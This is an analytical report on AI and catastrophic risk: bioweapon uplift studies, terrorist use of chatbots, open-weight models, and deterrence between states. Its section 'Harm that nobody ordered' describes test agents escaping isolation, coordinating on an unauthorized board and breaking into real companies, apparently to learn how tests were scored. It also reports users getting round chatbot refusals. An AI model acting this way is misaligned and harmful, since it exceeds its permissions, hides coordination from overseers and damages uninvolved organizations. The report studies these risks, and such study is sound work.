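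The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The experts and superforecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The margin of error on the main outcome includes a true success rate of about 17 per cent with AI, against 6.6 per cent without it.

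The study also differed from a real attack in ways that made the participants' work both easier and harder. They didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or hide from the police, and they did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend two years, and they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help.

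The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it didn't, which should make people more cautious about inferring danger from written tests. However, more than half of the novices used only the internet to teach themselves to grow cells, which is the sort of hands-on skill that sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley think people must learn from a mentor.

### What developers say about newer models

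GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants could use them only in its last weeks. Several generations of models have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and a result from the summer of 2025 can't rule out danger from later models. No trial published since then seems to have had novices do laboratory work with a 2026 model.

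The main evidence on whether AI puts mass destruction within reach of small groups is what developers say about their own systems. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

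By June 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a further threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The qualification "well-resourced" matters because an expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help a trained team a great deal before it helps a student much. If so, governments would gain first, and perhaps rich groups with some scientific staff, such as Aum, rather than the disturbed loner whom Amodei fears. But this rests largely on a company's assessment of its own product. The company has some reason to make its models sound powerful, but also to avoid crossing thresholds that would oblige it to pay for more protection.

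### A model of lone attackers

Even if a later trial found a large effect, it would be unclear how many more attacks to expect, since most people who learn to make a virus have no wish to release one. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate this for "lone wolves," which he defines as individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organization. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

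He starts with the number of people in each of three groups. He then estimates what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share somebody would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. In the scenario that worries him, AI makes ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates newly able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers to plan the rest of the operation. His main inputs, before and after AI reaches that level, are:

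| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

He gives an attack a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, which would typically kill 2.5 million people. He runs the model many times, drawing each input from a range around his estimate, and finds that the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent without the AI and about 1 per cent with it. If those rates stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 7 per cent without the AI and about 40 per cent with it. In the model, the AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, although in most years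 nobody would die.

In the table, AI also changes who the attackers would be. Multiplying down the columns, without allowing for anyone who is caught, gives biologists about half of the likely attempts before AI helps. Once it does, graduates in other subjects account for about 70 per cent, because there are so many of them.

Righetti acknowledges the uncertainty. His 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent a year, so its lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower central estimates, rising from 0.1 per cent without AI to 0.6 per cent with it. That is somewhat reassuring, but his numbers may have influenced theirs.

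The share of people who would try is probably the weakest input, because hardly anyone has ever tried. In the model, a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to make the attempt as another science graduate and thirty times as likely as anyone else. Amodei assumes roughly the opposite, that ability and the wish to kill at random seldom go together. Both views could be partly right if few people attempt what they believe they can't do. The low rates for untrained people would then reflect an expectation of failure as well as an unwillingness to kill. The model partly accounts for this by doubling those rates when AI makes the work easier. If AI actually raised them tenfold, the total risk would be several times higher.

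Experts also disagree about whether a virus copied from the published literature would spread. Many people may already be immune to it, and some of the research on dangerous strains may not apply outside the laboratory. They disagree too about how hard the laboratory work is. Hong's trial, on which Righetti is a co-author, is directly relevant to this question. Righetti's scenario requires AI to raise graduates' success rate by ten percentage points. The trial found a fall of 1.4 points on the main outcome, but its margin of error extends to a rise of nearly eleven. It is therefore some evidence that models in 2025 were below his threshold, but weaker evidence than the headline result suggests.

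An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be a catastrophe, but it would kill fewer than Covid-19 did and fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. If AI also helps people identify more dangerous viruses, the model's expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year. The model leaves out larger groups and states, so it probably understates the total biological risk. It also can't be tested against history. At 0.15 per cent a year, one would expect such an epidemic about once in 670 years, so the absence of one so far is very weak evidence about the model's accuracy.

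### What terrorists have done with AI

Terrorists use AI for practical work, but so far for ordinary kinds of violence. Federal prosecutors say that Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025, had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) mentions research that found a significant increase in plots involving commercial AI tools during 2025. Some increase was likely anyway, because so many people were using AI by then.

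The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgency in the country's north-east. She held 57 interviews in all, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other well-known systems for advice on weapons and explosives, on tactics during operations, and afterwards on what had gone wrong. One man said the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and lose 60, but had learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough.

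Both factions set up special units to question the systems and pass the answers to commanders. Most ordinary fighters weren't allowed to use the systems. Foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, came to the camps to give lessons, and between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The systems sometimes refused to answer, but the former members said trained users could often get round the refusals.

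In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich quotes a former commander who told her, "Trial and error can kill you" and "AI gives you accuracy". But in the best-known episode in her study, commanders used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross the trenches around army bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. The instructions were good enough for the commanders to try it, but their men still had to learn to ride a motorcycle over a trench. The same gap between knowing and doing appeared in the Boston laboratory, where the consequences for the learners were far less severe.

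The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI and organized itself to do so, since people from rival factions described similar arrangements. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helped. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. The former members could describe only what they saw and remembered, and those who believed in AI may have credited it with victories that had other causes. According to ADF Magazine, they were last involved with the groups in 2024, so most of what they described involved older models.

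tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje* reports that Google examined the findings and concluded that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse, while Meta said the study mostly concerned older versions of its models.

Juelich writes that these cases have not reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety researchers warn about. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That seems right for bombs and ambushes, where terrorists have usually preferred weapons that are cheap, simple and reliable. It is less obviously right for disease, where small improvements can multiply, as in Sandberg and Nelson's example. Some of Juelich's interviewees also said that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons. A group that already has trained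 staff, accounts and a habit of asking AI for help would have less preparation to do if it considered them again.

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading AI systems had given its investigators largely viable plans for terrorist attacks. Anthropic objected that the office had not compared these plans with what people could find without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

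The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published in October 2026, starts from the assumption that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened with AI's help. It examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to the attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. This is an improvement on general warnings, which are compatible with almost anything. But the predictions can be checked only after an attack, so a decade without one wouldn't tell us much about whether the paper's account of the danger was right.

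### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious conversations, close accounts and tell the police. A terrorist group that uses such a system in place of recruits avoids the risk that a recruit will inform on it, but the company may still report what the group has asked.

This protection disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Users can then retrain the model not to refuse, and nobody else sees their conversations with it. If the developer later discovers that the model is dangerous, it can't recall the copies. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) describes Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 27 leading models, in which open models without their safety controls complied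 with almost every request. A model that complies may still give a wrong answer.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through dangerous work. Even perfect safeguards on that model would protect the public only until an open-weight model could do the same. If that happened three months later, there would hardly have been enough time to design a vaccine trial, let alone change a law.

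Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best models. A gap remained a year later, though it was harder to express in months. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of general ability. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. These three models come from different Chinese companies, so the supply of strong open models wouldn't end if one company stopped releasing its weights.

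These scores don't measure skill in biology. An open model that trails in general might match the leaders in one dangerous field, or it might be weaker there than its scores suggest, particularly if its developer kept hazardous material out of the training data. The largest models also need expensive hardware, although a group with Aum's money could have rented it. Still, the delay limits what any safeguard on a closed model can achieve. It also makes the evidence from older models more useful. If the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, open models of the same standard probably don't either, and the danger from downloads depends on what the closed models of 2026 can already do.

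### Harm that nobody ordered

The discussion so far has been about people who want to cause harm with AI. But in July 2026 a group of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, broke into a company's systems though nobody had told them to.

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others to download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems, and they had gone beyond the test and attacked a real system.

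METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. The test involved about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic had disclosed a similar failure at the end of July, saying its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests.

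This was an accident, not misuse. OpenAI didn't want to attack Hugging Face and had nothing to gain from it. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and a break-in at one company is far less serious than a threat to civilization. But the incident doesn't fit the distinction between states, which retaliation can restrain, and terrorists, whom it can't.

OpenAI is a non-state actor, but it has offices, investors, valuable property and publicly known executives, so courts and regulators can punish it far more easily than they can punish a hidden cell. In this respect it resembles a state. Qi Haotian, a contributor to Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, writes that private companies often sit where state regulation meets non-state use. Fear of punishment can make such a company more careful, and may be why OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August.

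The agents had no such fear, and no person had decided to attack. A threat against OpenAI could have prevented the break-in only by leading its staff to build better barriers beforehand, and they seem to have believed their existing barriers were good enough. The problem is closer to Torres's example of the 500 people who might press a button by accident. A company that runs thousands of capable agents may therefore belong in Sotos's count of actors able to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody who works there would want one.

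## Whether AI weakens deterrence between states

Deterrence between nuclear powers works when each government expects to be able to retaliate after an attack and thinks waiting is safer than striking first. AI could weaken it in three ways. It could help an attacker find or disable the weapons meant for retaliation. It could mislead leaders or rush their decisions in a crisis. And if one country seemed likely to gain far more power from AI, its rivals could decide to attack before it did.

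### Finding and disabling the other side's weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, expose submarines in a "transparent ocean", or make missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation. The paper presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence that anyone is close to achieving them.

Research on older technology gives some support to the idea that AI could weaken deterrence. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy, and that the US Navy had been able to trail Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. AI could speed up part of the work of finding these forces, because machine learning is good at picking out unusual patterns in sonar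 recordings or satellite images, though it can't recover sounds that the sensors didn't pick up.

An attacker would also need near-perfect results. In the earlier example, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines still faced about a 71 per cent chance of retaliation. If AI raised his chance against each submarine to 95 per cent, he would sink all ten about 60 per cent of the time, and the chance of retaliation would be about 32 per cent. Because the harm from retaliation would be ten times what he stood to gain, attacking would be worthwhile only if his chance of sinking each submarine were above about 98.7 per cent, and he would have to sink them all at nearly the same moment. A single technique that exposed the whole fleet at once would bring him to that level much sooner.

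Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon a nuclear power has, and that dozens of warheads might remain. That seems right for the United States and Russia, but it is less reassuring for North Korea, whose arsenal is far smaller.

AI could also weaken deterrence through cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. AI agents have already broken into companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but there is no public evidence that AI has got into a nuclear command system. Delaney notes that governments can keep these systems physically separate from outside networks. This greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant with no internet connection, probably on a memory stick.

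Leaders who suspect, even wrongly, that hackers could cut them off from their missiles have a reason to let junior officers launch, as Eisenhower did, or to fire as soon as a warning arrives. Either policy would keep their threat to retaliate credible but raise the risk of an accidental war.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

There is better evidence that AI can mislead people in a crisis. In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military made plans to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when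 officials looked at the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with secret intercepts to reach the wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This may have been the more serious mistake, because readers trust that format and could not tell that the claim came from a chatbot. The story relies on anonymous sources, and Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* notes that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of the command had issued a statement.

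Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. This is an overstatement, because China could have responded to the boarding of a cargo ship in many ways. Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and no war followed. With AI, one analyst can produce a convincing false report more quickly, and officials have more such reports to check.

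Accurate information can also lead people to judge badly. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner and without further American deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent in a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

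The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because the smaller strike's 100,000 deaths looked moderate by comparison. The experiment didn't involve AI, and its participants weren't presidents or generals. But if software prepares a leader's list of options, it determines what each option is compared with. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) raises a similar worry about commanders who receive such lists under pressure, and adds that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

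### AI in nuclear command

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement and provided no means of checking that either side complied. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called it a valuable first step.

Scharre and Depp also said that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to both nuclear command and conventional forces. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because governments keep most of the details secret.

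The disagreement may matter less than it seems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI used for intelligence, targeting or cyber operations can shape a nuclear decision without being part of the launch system. The false report about the Chinese ship came from ordinary intelligence work. A promise to keep a person in charge also means little if that person has five minutes to decide and all the evidence comes from software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold regular, independent reviews of how its systems, including any AI they use, might fail. The Arms Control Association would add automatic barriers against AI-driven escalation and a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control.

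Some governments may be tempted to hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, because this could make a suicidal threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that Russian leaders would decide whether to launch, while others read that an automated system would launch if it detected intervention.

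According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, automation made the public over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and politicians about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most people didn't change their minds, and the result for politicians must be imprecise because the group was so small. But a modest effect could still tempt a government to build such a system, or to pretend that it had. The system would help an aggressor keep what it had seized, unlike the Soviet Perimeter system.

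### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight language-model agents each lead an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. They repeated the simulation with five different models. All five tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

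Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a smaller, battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or conceded what its opponent wanted, although some reduced their level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

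These results don't mean that AI would start a nuclear war in 95 per cent of real crises. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the rules presented nuclear weapons as a normal move in a contest. The models may have been imitating the many novels and strategy books in their training data, in which crises usually escalate. The study also had no human players for comparison, and people sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to fight.

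Payne's study is more useful as evidence against the assumption that a model trained on human writing will absorb the nuclear taboo and so be at least as cautious as a human adviser. The taboo had little visible effect in these games. A government that wants advice from a model in a crisis would therefore need to test it for that purpose, and the results might change with each new version.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

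The dangers described so far come from governments using AI as a tool in existing rivalries. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, worry more about a race to superintelligence. They argue that if only one country built it, that country might develop new weapons so quickly that other countries' arsenals could not protect them. If it lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that rival governments would stop the project to prevent either outcome, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

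A government could respond to a threatening project in increasingly drastic ways:

1. It spies on the project.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example by degrading the training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. It attacks data centres physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

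Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also want governments to tell each other in advance what steps they might take, so nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, and several of the proposals copy Cold War practice. Governments would agree not to put their largest AI projects in fortified bunkers, as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They would let rivals inspect their data centres and would build them far from cities, as they did with missile silos.

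Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and use it to answer critics who complained that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a government whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

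Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it, even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons. An open attack on an AI project in the United States or China would be much riskier than any of these.

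### Would governments really sabotage each other?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed, and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will take action that delays the American project by at least six months (60 per cent).
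- If both are true, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, and raising or lowering each by ten percentage points would change the result to 39 or 15 per cent.

One difficulty is deciding when to act, because AI improves gradually, without a clear signal like a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a limit at the point where AI systems carry out AI research without human help, which could make progress very fast. Delaney thinks even this is vague, since a country could approach it in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit by shutting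 down the power grid.

Their reply shows that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. But everybody would notice if the grid went down, whereas AI's share of research could rise from 60 to 70 per cent without any outsider knowing. The problem may soon arise in practice. The Arms Control Association cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research.

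Deterrence is harder if AI advances quickly. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that research by AI might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years. Nobody has seen the process happen, so both estimates are guesses. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to attack before the process began, based on suspicion.

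Sabotage might also fail. Delaney notes that a determined country could move its project underground or spread the training across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. This is a good argument against building underground but a weaker one against spreading out the training, which might become easier as methods improve.

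Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may give it little reason to stop. The objection is strongest when a country can make the attempt for much less than success would be worth. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 1,000 units and would have to spend 100 on the attempt. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is above 10 per cent, so rivals would have to succeed more than nine times in ten to discourage it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still helps if it makes a country choose slower and safer methods, or spend money on protection that it would have spent on research. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that the threat would deter every country from trying.

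The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. A country that depends on AI for its economy and armed forces might regard an attack on its data centres as an attack on both. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives governments agreed steps and a reason to accept inspections. They add that early, mild sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far.

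*Superintelligence Strategy* says one advantage of secret sabotage is that the victim may not notice it, because training runs are so unpredictable. This conflicts with the rest of the plan, since sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault can't serve as a warning. A nervous government might also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to build highly capable AI could completely dominate the losers. The prospect of such dominance is what makes sabotage attractive. They also think racing would increase the risk of nuclear instability and make safety research less effective. They allow that carefully designed deterrence measures might help, but they prefer cooperation, which they think would provide most of the benefits of winning with much less danger.

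### The US–China channel

The United States and China have begun to cooperate, though only a little. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November.

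On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US government tightened restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

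Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. Back in Washington the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

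A channel for AI incidents could be very useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident. Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end. A channel also works only if somebody thinks to use it. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship believed their intelligence was true, so they had no obvious reason to call Beijing and check.

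The channel does even less to reduce the fear of a rival's superintelligence. To be reassured, each government would need to know what the other is training, but neither has agreed to inspections. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### When waiting looks like losing

The argument from self-interest assumes that a ruler who does nothing will keep what he has. Japan's leaders in 1941 instead expected to become weaker every month, because the United States had cut off their oil and their reserves were shrinking. They attacked a country that many of them doubted they could defeat in a long war, because the alternative seemed to be giving up their empire without a fight.

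The United States faced a milder version of the same choice while it alone had atomic bombs, because it knew the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. Some people proposed attacking first, but the government waited. American leaders expected a Soviet bomb to make their country less safe, but few thought it would mean permanent defeat. A government that did expect permanent defeat from a rival's AI might behave more like Japan.

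The example of the ten submarines shows how much that belief changes the calculation. Suppose a state faces the original 71 per cent chance of retaliation if it attacks, considers permanent defeat as bad as nuclear retaliation, and would certainly prevent that defeat if its attack succeeded. Attacking would then be in its interest if it thought the chance of defeat was above about 71 per cent. Few governments would be that sure about a technology nobody has built, so they still have a strong self-interested reason not to launch a nuclear attack on a well-armed rival.

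Nuclear deterrence protects much less well against small attacks than against large ones. If a cyberattack on a data centre has a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, a government that sees a 30 per cent chance of permanent defeat if it holds back may decide to attack. After ten such attacks, the chance that at least one had led to nuclear war would be about 18 per cent. Each decision could be rational, and the government might never intend to fight a nuclear war.

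The belief in permanent defeat depends partly on whether retaliatory forces can survive. A country whose submarines remain hidden can still threaten terrible damage to a rival with much better AI, so it can probably avoid being conquered. It might lose markets and influence, but that is easier to live with than losing its independence. Protecting submarines and command systems from AI may therefore give the country that is behind in AI a reason to wait, as well as guarding against a surprise attack.

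## Whether states can stop the actors they cannot deter

A government's restraint doesn't stop others from attacking, as the 2001 anthrax letters showed. Stopping them takes continuous work, such as guarding uranium, checking customers and sharing intelligence with countries that may not be friendly.

The wish to survive can motivate a government both to show restraint itself and to prevent attacks by others. A cult's plague would kill its citizens and ruin its economy as surely as an enemy state's would. But restraint costs a government almost nothing, while prevention is expensive and works only if other governments do their share. A government can therefore fear bioterrorism and still do too little to prevent it.

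### Threats that reach terrorists indirectly

Critics usually argue that threats don't work on terrorists because terrorists are irrational, many of them are willing to die, and nobody knows where to find them. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, answer that most groups are rational enough to be deterred, since they rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Even when the attacker is willing to die, a large attack needs leaders, financiers and suppliers, some of whom value their money and freedom more than the cause. A banker, for example, may stop sending money if he expects to go to prison.

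They recommend punishing people at the early stages of a plot, when its success is still uncertain. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 units and would lose 1,000 if the police caught him. If the plot has a 5 per cent chance of working when he joins, his expected gain is 5 units, and any chance of arrest above 0.5 per cent should deter him. If the plot were already 80 per cent likely to work, the chance of arrest would have to be above 8 per cent to deter him. But the police find early stages harder to detect, which reduces the advantage.

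Terrorists who don't fear death may still be deterred by threats to their cause. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for self-government in the southern Philippines, cared more about its own region than about al-Qaeda's war with the United States. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its aims on the understanding that it would not work with al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that attacking every group alike would have driven the groups to work together. A government can also save its harshest response for the largest attacks, which gives a group a reason to limit its violence.

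Deterrence requires an outcome that both sides prefer to an all-out fight. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that it is impossible when two sides want exactly opposite things. A group that wants to kill everyone comes close to this, since no government can offer it part of what it wants. Threats might still deter the people who sell it equipment or rent it a building, but only if those people have some reason to suspect what it is doing.

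### Sponsors and stolen bombs

A hostile government might hope to escape retaliation by giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists and denying involvement. The political scientists Lieber and Press argued in 2013 that this would fail because the victim would find out who had supplied the weapon. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*, they examined more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008 to see how often investigators had identified those responsible.

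The rate increased with the number of deaths. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) reports a rate of 40 per cent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 per cent for those that killed more than 100. The rate was 97 per cent for attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

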